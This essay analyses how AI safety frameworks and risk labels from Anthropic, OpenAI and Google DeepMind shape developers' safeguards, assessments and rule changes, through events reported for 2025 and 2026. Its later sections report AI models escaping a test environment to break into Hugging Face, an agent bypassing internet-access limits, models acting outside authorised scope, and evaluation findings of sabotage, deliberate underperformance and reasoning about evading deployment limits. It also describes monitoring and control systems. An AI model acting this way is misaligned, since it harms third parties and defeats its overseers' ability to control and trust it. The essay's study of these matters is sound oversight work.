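In August 2025, Google DeepMind released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of Gemini that explores several lines of reasoning before it answers. The model had reached the early-warning alert for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but Google DeepMind had not determined that it had reached the Critical Capability Level. An alert already leads to a response plan, so safeguard work may increase at that point. Researchers who compared models just above and just below the Critical Capability Level might then find no jump in safeguard work, even if the framework had a large effect. They would need to look for a jump at the alert threshold, but they couldn't tell from Deep Think alone whether there was one.

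OpenAI released GPT-5 the same month and treated its reasoning version as High in biology, again as a precaution. It could extend the safeguards it had already built for ChatGPT agent, so the second High label may have taken much less work to act on than the first, even if both models ended up with similar safeguards. GPT-5 was also more capable than o3, so comparing those two models isolates the label's effect less well than comparing ChatGPT agent with o3.

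### Is caution just a response to capability?

A developer's beliefs about capabilities can lead it to treat two models very differently, even without risk labels. Suppose it believes there is a 40% chance that one model is dangerous and a 5% chance that another is. Releasing a dangerous model without safeguards would do 100 units of harm. Safeguards would prevent that harm, but the computing power they use and the requests they wrongly block would amount to a loss of 20 units. The expected harm without safeguards is 40 units for the first model and 5 for the second, so safeguards are worthwhile only for the first.

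Probably the best objection to reading the Opus 4 case as a label effect is that Anthropic had better evidence that Sonnet 4 wasn't dangerous than it had for Opus 4, so we would expect a careful company to protect Opus 4 more strongly even without labels. The objection is weaker for ChatGPT agent and o3, because OpenAI thought its earlier models were close to the threshold too. It would have to rely on the agent's new abilities, or on OpenAI becoming more worried between April and July.

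The explanations differ on what a company would do once it has built a classifier and can add it to a second model at a much lower cost. If the cost in the example falls from 20 units to 3, the developer should protect the less worrying model too, because 3 is less than the expected harm of 5. A company following labels would still leave that model unprotected. Anthropic had working classifiers when it released Sonnet 4 but kept the model at ASL-2. This fits the label explanation slightly better, but only if Anthropic saw a meaningful chance that Sonnet 4 was dangerous. If it thought the chance was close to zero, even an existing classifier would not have been worth the extra computing power and the legitimate questions it would block.

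Anthropic's wish to practise running safeguards complicates both explanations. A company that puts safeguards on a model partly for practice is doing some of the work to protect later models. It would choose its most advanced model for this because that model is likely to resemble its successors, and it might do so even if the model's own scores gave little cause for concern.

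## Do developers delay, seek or redefine labels?

The consequences of a label can influence whether a developer applies it. OpenAI had been preparing biological safeguards for months before it labelled ChatGPT agent High, so the label probably required less new work than it would have a year earlier. A developer that would have to stop training for a year after applying a label has far more reason to hesitate.

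In an invented example, reviewers are unsure whether a model has crossed a threshold. The company would lose 10 units to delays and extra safeguards if it applied the label, and 100 units if it left the label off a model that had crossed the threshold. If it only wanted to minimise its expected losses, it would apply the label when the chance that the model had crossed the threshold was above 10%. If applying the label instead meant losing 60 units, it would do so only when the chance was above 60%. A model with a 30% chance of being over the threshold would get the label in the first case but not in the second, although neither the model nor the wording of the threshold had changed.

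A label can also have benefits, such as good press. If 10 units of benefit offset 10 units of harm to the company, it would label any model that had the slightest chance of being dangerous.

Under safety frameworks, the consequences of a label aren't supposed to affect the decision about whether a model has crossed the threshold. But that decision involves judgement, and the people making it know what the consequences would be.

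### What Anthropic's old policy achieved

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and replaced it with a very different version, 3.0, in February 2026. Anthropic wrote in its explanation of the change that the old policy had pushed it to build stronger safeguards, especially the classifiers it needed to meet the ASL-3 standard.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky (2026) says he believes that Anthropic's models would not have become as resistant to jailbreaks without something like the policy. He led the revision and had worked on the policy full-time since January 2025. By his account, researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because of the policy. Other teams had to build the classifiers into the systems that run Claude, handle complaints about wrongly blocked questions, decide on exemptions, and make sure partner companies offering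 Claude used the same filters. Many of these people were busy with other work and had their own views on what was dangerous, but they all knew the company had publicly declared the goal. Later, when someone proposed loosening a filter, colleagues often pointed out that Anthropic would have to explain the change in its next report on the safeguards.

This is close to what Bowker and Star's theory predicts, since the policy coordinated people who disagreed about the danger. Karnofsky's account is unusually direct evidence that a framework changed a developer's conduct, because he saw the decisions from inside. He also criticises the old policy enough elsewhere that he isn't simply defending it. But he helped develop the idea of such policies, and he credits the whole policy, not the label on any one model. He is also unsure whether the resistance to jailbreaks was worth the effort.

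The effect on security was more mixed. According to Karnofsky, the policy led Anthropic to concentrate on protecting its models' weights, especially by limiting how fast data could leave its systems. He worries that the company neglected routine security work that would have helped against many kinds of attack. Espeland and Sauder found that law schools similarly directed money and attention to whatever counted towards their ranking.

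Staff also disagreed about what the label required. Some thought ASL-3 security should stop even skilled employees with authorised access from stealing the weights, a standard Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it did not have to, and he says Anthropic would probably have met that lower standard without the limits on outgoing data.

### How a costly label puts pressure on the assessment

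The old policy left the levels above ASL-3 largely undefined. Karnofsky says people generally took it to mean that Anthropic would have to protect its weights from state-backed attackers once its models reached certain thresholds for weapons and automated AI research. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable probability that models would reach those thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to be ready by then without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so tightly that the effect would be much the same. In a report Anthropic cites, the research organisation RAND describes its highest standard of weight security as "currently not possible".

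Karnofsky argues that a pause by Anthropic alone would have achieved little, because the evidence of danger would not have convinced anyone else. Nine months after labelling Opus 4, and despite a well-funded randomised trial, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high and couldn't show that it was low. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity" and writes that pre-set capability levels turned out to be "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Laboratory studies didn't settle the question, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the studies ended. Karnofsky expects that a pause in this situation would have looked like a false alarm and made it easier for Anthropic's competitors to raise money and recruit staff.

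Declaring a model over one of the higher thresholds would therefore have greatly damaged Anthropic, with little visible benefit to the public. As a result, Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", and similar pressure to judge that safeguards were on track. He later explained that he meant psychological pressure, not pressure from executives, and he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions.

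The burden a label imposes matters most when the evidence is ambiguous, as Anthropic says it has been for its models. In the invented example, reviewers who put the chance of danger at 2% would leave the label off whether the burden was 10 units or 60, and reviewers who put it at 98% would apply it in both cases. The size of the burden changes the decision only for estimates in between.

Karnofsky's admission is good evidence that the pressure existed, because companies have little reason to volunteer such things. It is weaker evidence that the pressure changed a label, which he denies. He was also arguing for removing the burdensome consequences, so he had a reason to stress the harm they caused. Anthropic's decision that Claude Opus 4.6 was below its threshold for automated AI research is a natural place to look for an effect, because the company admitted that the assessment was becoming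 more subjective. But a careful reviewer under no pressure might have made the same decision.

### What version 3.0 changed

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, compare the old policy with the new one.

| | Before | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Anthropic would pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place | No commitment to pause |
| Future levels | Safeguards for two levels beyond current capabilities | Safeguards for the next capability level only |
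| Theft of weights by states | Anthropic commits to protection at a higher level | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| Automated AI research | Two thresholds, the first at replacing an entry-level remote researcher | One threshold, at fitting two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Included | Removed |

Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections, so it did not lower any safeguard already in place. It did remove references to ASL-4 standards. The company considered keeping the higher levels and defining them so they were easy to meet, but decided this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

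Anthropic's main reason for dropping its promise to pause development was competition. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the new policy's argument that if careful companies stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

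Anthropic's change to its research thresholds is the clearest redefinition of a label. A model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher but sped up AI progress by only 50% would have crossed the first of the old thresholds. Anthropic would then have had to make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Under version 3.0, the same model would cross no research threshold.

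The revision came in the same month that Anthropic described the old threshold as hard to rule out, but it was probably not a reaction to one model's results. Karnofsky had been pushing for it since February 2025. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee whom Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, recalled that staff had been able to see drafts close to the final version for at least three months. But Karnofsky did want the revision done before the higher thresholds became urgent, so the prospect of those labels influenced when the company changed its rules.

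People disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. The old policy always had an escape clause. The first version reserved it for an "extreme emergency", but the second allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund already thought the company was unlikely to pause. Karnofsky doubts that any leading AI company would slow down significantly because of such a policy.

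Oliver Habryka, who helps run the online forum LessWrong, disagreed with Karnofsky, replying that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Thomas agreed that the company's text and its employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 had made the commitments sound much firmer than they now looked, and called this poor judgement.

If Karnofsky is right about pausing, Anthropic would probably have continued its work after crossing one of the higher thresholds, but it would have had to break or rewrite a promise in public. The company would have reason to avoid that, which could influence an assessment even if nobody expected a pause.

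### Whether the pressure went away

One critic, who posts as aysja, replied to Karnofsky that the new policy removes the commitment but leaves the conflict of interest behind it. A company that makes money from powerful models will always have a reason to call them safe, and that reason gets stronger as the models improve. If this pressure was distorting Anthropic's judgement, aysja argued, people should doubt whether the company can govern itself, yet it responded by committing itself to even less. The new policy would also leave Anthropic free to release very unsafe models.

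Karnofsky answered that people often feel pressure not to admit they were wrong, and that this doesn't show a failure of governance. He also rejected the assumption that a stricter commitment is always less reckless. He thinks the new policy makes it easier for Anthropic to write honestly about risk in its regular Risk Reports, because admitting a danger no longer triggers consequences he considers unreasonable.

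Both have a point. In the example, version 3.0 reduces Anthropic's loss from applying the label from 60 units to something smaller, so Anthropic should need less evidence before it admits that a model is over a threshold. The loss doesn't fall to zero, because customers and regulators may still react badly. The admission also now requires less of the company. A policymaker who wants labels to give accurate information might prefer the new arrangement, while one who wants them to force a company to stop would prefer the old one, provided the company applied the label.

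Williams and Freund were unhappy with the change at first but came to see it more positively. They argue that if Anthropic had kept the pause and relied on the escape clause, it would have had a different bad incentive, to claim that its own models added little to the risk from everyone else's. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, liked the new emphasis on transparency but, as Mowshowitz reports, feared that without clear thresholds, danger could build up gradually and no single moment would prompt alarm.

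Future labels could show who is right. If the pause was the main source of pressure, Anthropic should now be quicker than it was before February 2026 to declare that models with similarly ambiguous results have crossed thresholds. If it is just as reluctant, the pressure probably came from elsewhere.

### Other changes to the rules

Critics had already accused Anthropic of changing its rules. In 2023 it promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. It released Opus 4 under ASL-3 in May 2025, and Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that the policy at the time contained no public definition of ASL-4. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked.

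The word "quietly" was only partly fair. Obsolete later added that the main list of revisions did not highlight the change, but a marked-up document linked from Anthropic's website discussed it. Anthropic also pointed out that its policy set out capability thresholds for the next level, but Obsolete maintained that the detailed "warning sign evaluations" Anthropic had originally promised were still missing.

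Anthropic may have been more willing to apply ASL-3 to Opus 4 as a precaution because it had dropped its 2023 promise to finish defining ASL-4 first. Under that promise, applying the label would have taken more work or delayed the release.

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause that lets it lower a label's safeguards when a rival has weaker ones, which could have had a similar effect. Digital Watch's *OpenAI updates safety rules amid AI race* connects this with growing pressure to release models faster. The clause does not change when a model counts as High, but it reduces the disadvantage of the label against less careful competitors. Three months later, OpenAI labelled ChatGPT agent High without definitive evidence. The order of events fits the idea that developers apply a label more readily when it requires less of them, but OpenAI gave other reasons and added extensive safeguards anyway.

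In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework again. Axios reported that models were now approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds, and that most of the document dated from 2023. OpenAI already had two reasons to act, Astra and a July incident in which another unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two advocacy groups had told Fortune (2026), for an article on whether OpenAI had already crossed its own safety limits, that the July incident seemed to meet the Critical criteria. If it did, the label on Astra came late.

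Like Anthropic, OpenAI was revising its rules as its models approached the labels that carry the most demanding requirements. But the measures it announced with the revision were stricter than before. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a new system that monitors models during training and testing, and pages staff if a model seems to have broken through an important security barrier. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that the system adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it monitors.

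The new monitoring rule depends on capability as well as labels. It covers training by reinforcement learning (in which a model learns from rewards) and tests that involve tools, for every model at least as capable as an earlier one called Sol. Once OpenAI judged that Astra might be Critical, an additional rule required the company to monitor all of Astra's work with tools. Because the first rule uses Sol as its cut-off, reviewers have to compare two models instead of interpreting a phrase like "hardened real-world critical systems". That leaves less room for pressure to affect the answer, although people can still disagree about which model is more capable.

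These steps don't show how the rewrite will affect the labels. OpenAI could tighten monitoring and still soften the rule that it must halt development at Critical until it has specified adequate safeguards.

### Avoiding the EU's line

The EU's threshold of 10^25 training operations is harder for a company to dispute than a description in words, but the company can stay below it by using less computation to train its model.

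The temptation to stay below the threshold depends on how large a model the developer had planned. A company that intended to use 1.1 × 10^25 operations could do so by cutting about 9% of the training, and might hardly notice the difference in quality, while one that intended to use 10^26 would have to cut 90%. Avoidance is therefore much more plausible among smaller developers than among the companies that build the most capable models. Even for smaller developers it may not work, because the Commission can designate a model below the threshold.

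Outsiders would find this kind of avoidance hard to detect. They could look for an unusual number of models just below 10^25, but many developers don't publish how much computation they used, and an outside estimate would have to be accurate to within a few per cent to tell whether a model was above or below the threshold. Arguments that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk would be easier to interpret, because the developer has to submit them to the Commission. If the Commission published these arguments, outsiders could judge from their number and quality how much companies want to avoid the class.

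### Labels as publicity

A risk label can also bring a company praise. After OpenAI labelled ChatGPT agent High, Nikki Teran, a consultant for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, praised the company in *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards* for applying the label without definitive evidence of risk, and recommended the same approach to other developers. The Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, published the article.

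This shows that a reward exists, but not that OpenAI applied the label to get it. Teran also praised the company's system card and outside testing and asked how well the safeguards would resist jailbreaks, so the label alone might not have earned the praise. The label also led to *Fortune*'s alarming headline about bioweapons.

Even before risk labels existed, some people suspected AI companies of calling their products dangerous to advertise them. In February 2019, OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 but held back the full version, citing concerns about misuse. Some researchers accused the company of seeking publicity. OpenAI released the full model that November. Critics made a similar accusation in 2026, when Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview.

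Neither case involved a formal label for the danger. OpenAI had no safety framework in 2019, and Anthropic's policy had no threshold for cyberattacks. If these releases were meant as publicity, the companies got it by restricting access and describing the danger, and a label would have added little. The cases are therefore better evidence about the appeal of seeming dangerous than about whether companies seek labels.

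A company's motives are easier to judge from what it gives up than from what it says. A company that only wanted attention would choose a frightening label with cheap safeguards and avoid measures that customers dislike. Anthropic's ASL-3 classifiers use computing power and sometimes block legitimate questions, so publicity alone is an unlikely explanation for that label. Restricted access is harder to interpret because it reduces sales at first, but may also impress the selected customers and reduce demand for computing power that the company doesn't have.

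The reward for a label probably depends on its severity. Teran praised a label that let OpenAI release its product on time. Karnofsky expects that if Anthropic paused to raise an alarm, it would look "deluded and over-alarmist". If they are both right about how people react, companies have some reason to seek mild danger labels and a strong reason to avoid labels that would stop their work.

### Did other companies copy Anthropic?

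Anthropic writes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months" of its own. That is accurate for OpenAI, which first published its framework in December 2023, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. Google DeepMind published its framework eight months after Anthropic's, in May 2024. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies with similar frameworks and believe many of them based theirs on Anthropic's.

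But the companies had other reasons to write similar documents. Karnofsky and METR developed and promoted the basic idea in 2023, so some of the resemblance may come from a shared source. Most of the 11 frameworks appeared after the 2024 summit in Seoul, where companies promised governments that they would publish them. Anthropic's example may have made that promise easier to agree on, but it can't be the only reason the companies published similar frameworks.

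The claim is weaker for specific safeguards. Anthropic notes that some companies have introduced classifiers for biological weapons similar to its own. But OpenAI was monitoring o3 for requests related to biological weapons a month before Anthropic released Opus 4. OpenAI may have known about Anthropic's plans, which were public by October 2024. Both companies were also seeing their models get better at biology, which could have led them to the same solution independently.

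Companies may copy exceptions as well as safeguards. Anthropic broadened its escape clause in October 2024, and OpenAI added a comparable one six months later. Both clauses require the company to be open about the risk if it uses them. Google DeepMind has a similar exception for security. Here too, the similarity may come from a shared source, because METR had recommended this kind of flexibility in 2023.

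Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their commitments without adopting Anthropic's new transparency measures. OpenAI instead made its monitoring stricter in August 2026, although the break-in at Hugging Face explains that change better than anything Anthropic did. That month, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both offering models to selected partners first and slowing some releases. Every major AI developer had recently reported cyber incidents, so the two companies could have been reacting to those rather than to each other.

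Version 3.0 commits Anthropic to making a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if it has strong evidence that they work better than its own and the cost is comparable. A label that led OpenAI to build better safeguards could therefore lead Anthropic to build them too, even for a model that Anthropic had not labelled.

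## Does a label bind the developer once it is applied?

A label can bind a developer only if people can tell what it requires and whether the developer has done it. In February 2026, OpenAI and its critics disagreed about which safeguards a model needed because OpenAI had labelled it High in cybersecurity. In July, critics argued that a model had reached the Critical level, but OpenAI disagreed and had not applied that label.

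### What the High label brought to GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software and the first the company treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes this as a precaution. The company had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold, but the model was the first to pass the indicative thresholds on all three of its cybersecurity tests. Chief executive Sam Altman left out the uncertainty when he announced the model, calling it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026).

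The previous version, GPT-5.2-Codex, did not have the label. OpenAI tested both models, and so did Irregular, an outside security company.

| Test | GPT-5.2-Codex (not High) | GPT-5.3-Codex (High) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: professional hacking puzzles | Same level | Same level |
| OpenAI: flaws in web applications | 87% | 90% |
| OpenAI: 15 simulated network attacks | 53% | 80% |
| Irregular: network attacks | 68% | 86% |
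| Irregular: finding and exploiting flaws | 75% | 72% |
| Irregular: avoiding detection | 52% | 53% |

OpenAI had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High because it was not consistent enough. The company measures consistency with the test on web applications, where the newer model scored only three points higher. OpenAI ran 34 tasks three times each, so the newer model had about three more successes in 102 attempts, a difference that chance could easily produce.

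The models make an imperfect threshold comparison because they differed on more than that test. GPT-5.3-Codex also completed 12 of the simulated network attacks, compared with 8 for its predecessor, and OpenAI considered several of the new successes a real advance. In Irregular's tests, however, GPT-5.2 Thinking, another model without the label, beat GPT-5.3-Codex on network attacks (100%) and on finding and exploiting flaws (80%), though Irregular ran the older models with different software. These results don't show that OpenAI chose the wrong label, but they do show that the capability gap between the labelled model and the unlabelled ones depends on the test.

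OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex to refuse harmful requests, such as writing malware, while still helping with legitimate security work. It had already trained GPT-5.2-Codex the same way, so the new label can't have caused this approach.

The monitoring and access rules are more plausible effects of the label. A two-stage system checks users' requests, the model's use of tools and its answers. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a guide for software developers, says the system sends suspicious traffic to GPT-5.2, which is less capable at hacking. Users who lose access this way can regain it by verifying their identity through the Trusted Access for Cyber programme, and companies can apply for a whole team. OpenAI also records strikes against each account.

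These limits were fairly light. Anyone who logged in could use all of the model's cyber abilities by default, and only people who often used the riskier ones had to verify their identity. OpenAI expected the rerouting to affect a very small share of traffic.

OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misuse before the company could release a model rated High, and the company put them in place, so in that respect the label did bind it. But OpenAI says the safeguards took months of work, so staff must have begun well before the release, and perhaps before anyone had decided on the label. The Safety Advisory Group both determines whether a model is High and judged that these safeguards were good enough.

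### The safeguards OpenAI left out

For large-scale internal use of a model rated High in cybersecurity, the framework also requires safeguards against the model itself acting harmfully, for example by deceiving its developers or sabotaging their research. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards.

In *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI said these safeguards are necessary only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. The company had concluded that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. It also conceded that its framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had used the system card to clarify what it meant.

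Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should in any case have clarified the rule before releasing the model. Readers of the framework could not have known about the condition until OpenAI relied on it.

Even if we accept OpenAI's reading, it applied the condition inconsistently. OpenAI labelled the model High because it couldn't rule out that the model was High. For long-range autonomy, a spokesperson said that the model "did not demonstrate" the ability on indirect tests and that internal experts agreed, but OpenAI has no definitive test for it. The company therefore treated uncertainty as a reason for caution about the label but not about autonomy. If it had put the chance that the model was High at 30%, and the chance that it had long-range autonomy at 30% too, it would have applied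 the label but could have left out the safeguards.

OpenAI wrote that the model's success in the simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". This improvement makes it harder to be confident that the model was still below whatever level OpenAI had in mind, though it doesn't prove that the model had reached it. The Midas Project added that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already led international rankings for completing long tasks alone.

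The evidence on whether the model would misbehave was mixed. When Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, told GPT-5.3-Codex to sabotage another model's training, it scored 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex. It rarely deceived anyone without being told to, though it sometimes underperformed on purpose and in some cases reasoned about avoiding limits on its own deployment. Given these results, someone worried about sabotage would have wanted the missing safeguards whether or not the model had a High label.

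The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argues that companies tend not to keep safety commitments that conflict with releasing a model. The GPT-5.3-Codex case supports a narrower claim. OpenAI met the clear requirement, which it had prepared for, and chose the less demanding interpretation of the unclear one.

### How California's law makes a label matter in court

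SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, was the first American law to regulate the developers of the most advanced AI models, according to *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*, a summary by the law firm Jenner & Block. The law requires large developers to publish and follow their safety frameworks, and it forbids misleading statements about whether they have done so.

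OpenAI's framework, not the law, defines "High" and specifies which safeguards a High model needs, but the law requires OpenAI to follow its framework. Once OpenAI calls a model High, leaving out a required safeguard can therefore break state law. A developer whose framework had no category for cyberattacks could release an identical model without the same legal risk.

This makes applying a label more burdensome and gives a company's lawyers a reason to interpret the resulting duties narrowly. The law also leaves the company in control of the text. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, described the law's minimum as little more than adopting a plan of the company's own choice, being honest about it, and "changing it as needed". How much the law binds OpenAI may depend on whether a court would accept a clarification the company published on the same day as the model.

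No court appears to have ruled on that. In February, the California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. Attorney General Rob Bonta later opened an investigation into a different matter, the July break-in at Hugging Face, and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued the company on 16 November.

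The caption of California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models without enough protection, misled the public about its precautions, and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". Because the unfair competition law also covers illegal business practices, the state could in principle use a breach of SB 53 to support its case. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the state is seeking $2,500 per violation, which is far below the $1 million maximum under SB 53. The state also wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make the company give up profits from the risky ones, according to Associated Press' *California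 Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit singles out the company over a problem that every major AI developer has found.

A public nuisance claim concerns the danger a company creates, regardless of how it labels its models, so a developer that avoided labels to escape SB 53 would still face this kind of suit. A label could even hurt the developer in court. The state argues that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, and a published High rating is evidence of what a company knew.

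### Was the Critical label late?

Two OpenAI models that had escaped from an isolated test environment broke into Hugging Face in July. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had labelled High in cybersecurity, and the other was a more capable, unreleased model.

Calvin, Johnston and the AI Policy Network's Peter Wildeford told Fortune that the incident seemed to put OpenAI's models at or near the Critical level. Calvin asked whether OpenAI disputed this and whether it would have Critical safeguards in place before continuing. OpenAI did not answer the question about the label. A spokesperson called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report.

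Johnston also explained how OpenAI could dispute the label. One route to Critical requires a model to find unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and the flaws it found may not have included the most severe kind, such as those that give an attacker control of an operating system. The other route involves a hardened target, and people could still argue about whether Hugging Face was one. Wildeford thought that if the incident didn't count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

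OpenAI partly answered this on 7 August, when it wrote that it had assessed its previous models, including Sol, as High rather than Critical. It didn't name the unreleased model. When it designated Astra as Critical on 1 September, it called Astra the first model at that level, which implies that the unreleased model never got the label. OpenAI also wrote that Astra had no part in the break-in.

The incident reopened the February dispute. Johnston pointed out that OpenAI had defended leaving out safeguards because GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, whereas the models that attacked Hugging Face had reportedly worked by themselves for days. He thought the safeguards were now required even on OpenAI's own reading. OpenAI monitored some internal work at the time, but it acknowledged in August that this monitoring hadn't covered every training run and test in which a model could use tools.

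The main safeguards for a High model are required before release, and these models were still being tested. OpenAI believes, based on later tests, that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in. If so, OpenAI already had effective safeguards, but the High label had not led it to use them during testing, where the harm began.

### From the incident to the release of Astra

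The table sets OpenAI's decisions in the summer of 2026 against the requirements of its framework.

| Date | Event | What the framework required | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | Models under test break into Hugging Face | Sol's High label required no halt in development | Stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools with internet access, then restored some of this work under new controls |
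| After the incident | OpenAI strengthens its training systems | No halt at High | Paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release |
| 7 August | OpenAI cannot rule out Critical for Astra | Work on safeguards once a model seems likely to cross a threshold | Paused Astra work that did not meet new security controls; monitored all its use as an agent |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces the training pause | No halt before a determination | Kept its largest planned training run on hold; continued smaller ones |
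| 28 August | New safety and security requirements are in place | No halt before a determination | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | OpenAI designates Astra as Critical | Halt development until it has specified Critical safeguards | Announced no new halt; kept some smaller experiments on hold |
| 3 September | Release begins | Safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk | Limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers at first |

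The release date comes from AFP's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026), and the model's public name is GPT-6 Astra.

To justify the Critical label, OpenAI reported that Astra got a perfect score on a test of writing exploits for known flaws. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in software used by web browsers. Astra did far better than Sol on the second test, and found two flaws that nobody had known about. Specialists also had Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it produced working attacks on both. The definition of Critical requires success against "many" hardened critical systems, and OpenAI described two. It may have tested more, but its decision still involved judging that the evidence would generalise.

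The label's most demanding consequence is a halt in development, but applying it did not halt any of OpenAI's work. The company had restarted its largest training run four days before it applied the label, after putting new requirements in place. OpenAI could fairly claim to have followed the rule, since the framework requires a halt only until the company has specified adequate safeguards.

But the order of events could also mean that OpenAI waited to apply the label until it would no longer interrupt the company's work. Some Astra training continued after 7 August. If OpenAI had declared the model Critical that day, it would have had to show that the safeguards it had specified by then met the Critical standard.

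In February, OpenAI couldn't rule out that GPT-5.3-Codex was High, so it treated the model as High from release. In August, it couldn't rule out that Astra was Critical and tightened its controls, but it took another 25 days to designate the model. We would expect this if developers hesitate more over more burdensome labels. But OpenAI may also have waited because the results that alarmed it in August were only a few days old, whereas by February it had finished testing GPT-5.3-Codex and built its safeguards. Waiting for more evidence before making a formal decision is reasonable if the interim precautions are strong enough.

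### Safeguards that followed capability and conduct

In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. OpenAI places stricter limits on accounts it considers risky. After release, another system monitors Astra's reasoning and actions and can stop a task that seems unauthorised. OpenAI expected these measures to interrupt some legitimate work at first.

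We can't credit the Critical label with all of this. Astra was much more capable than Sol, and OpenAI wrote that it had strengthened its cyber safeguards with each launch since February, even though its models stayed at High throughout. The sceptic's view predicts this growth within a single class, whereas staff who relied only on the label would have had no reason to add more safeguards. The safeguards could also have grown because OpenAI was learning how people attacked the earlier ones.

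The labels also miss something that mattered a great deal in July, which is whether a model will do harm that nobody asked for. OpenAI put its models in a simulated version of the test that had gone wrong, with the hardest tasks and some tempting targets nearby. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to get into those targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. So the model with the higher label behaved better. An engineer who had only the labels would have guarded Astra more closely than Sol, and might have been wrong about which one was more likely to attack somebody. (Astra could do more damage if it did misbehave, so close monitoring still made sense.)

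OpenAI did not announce a new capability label when it paused work on its most capable models in late September. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traced the decision to 20 September, when an agent in a training run got around a limit on its internet access. The pause covered other training, testing and tool use for those models. OpenAI had also just disclosed that its agents had interacted unexpectedly with websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

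OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). If GPT-6.1 Astra was at least as good at hacking as GPT-6 Astra, which seems likely for a successor, both would belong in the Critical class, and the class alone couldn't explain why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after releasing GPT-6 Astra.

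The Critical label may still have contributed to OpenAI's decision. OpenAI had written that models with Astra's cyber capabilities must meet a very high standard of alignment, meaning that they reliably do what their developers intend. A weaker model with the same test results might have passed. If so, the Critical level set the standard, the tests showed that GPT-6.1 Astra did not meet it, and neither alone explains the decision.

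### What the order of events can prove

The designation on 1 September came after every pause that summer, so it can't have caused them unless staff acted in anticipation of it. The remaining possible causes are the July incident, the test results on Astra, and the announcement on 7 August that OpenAI couldn't rule out Critical.
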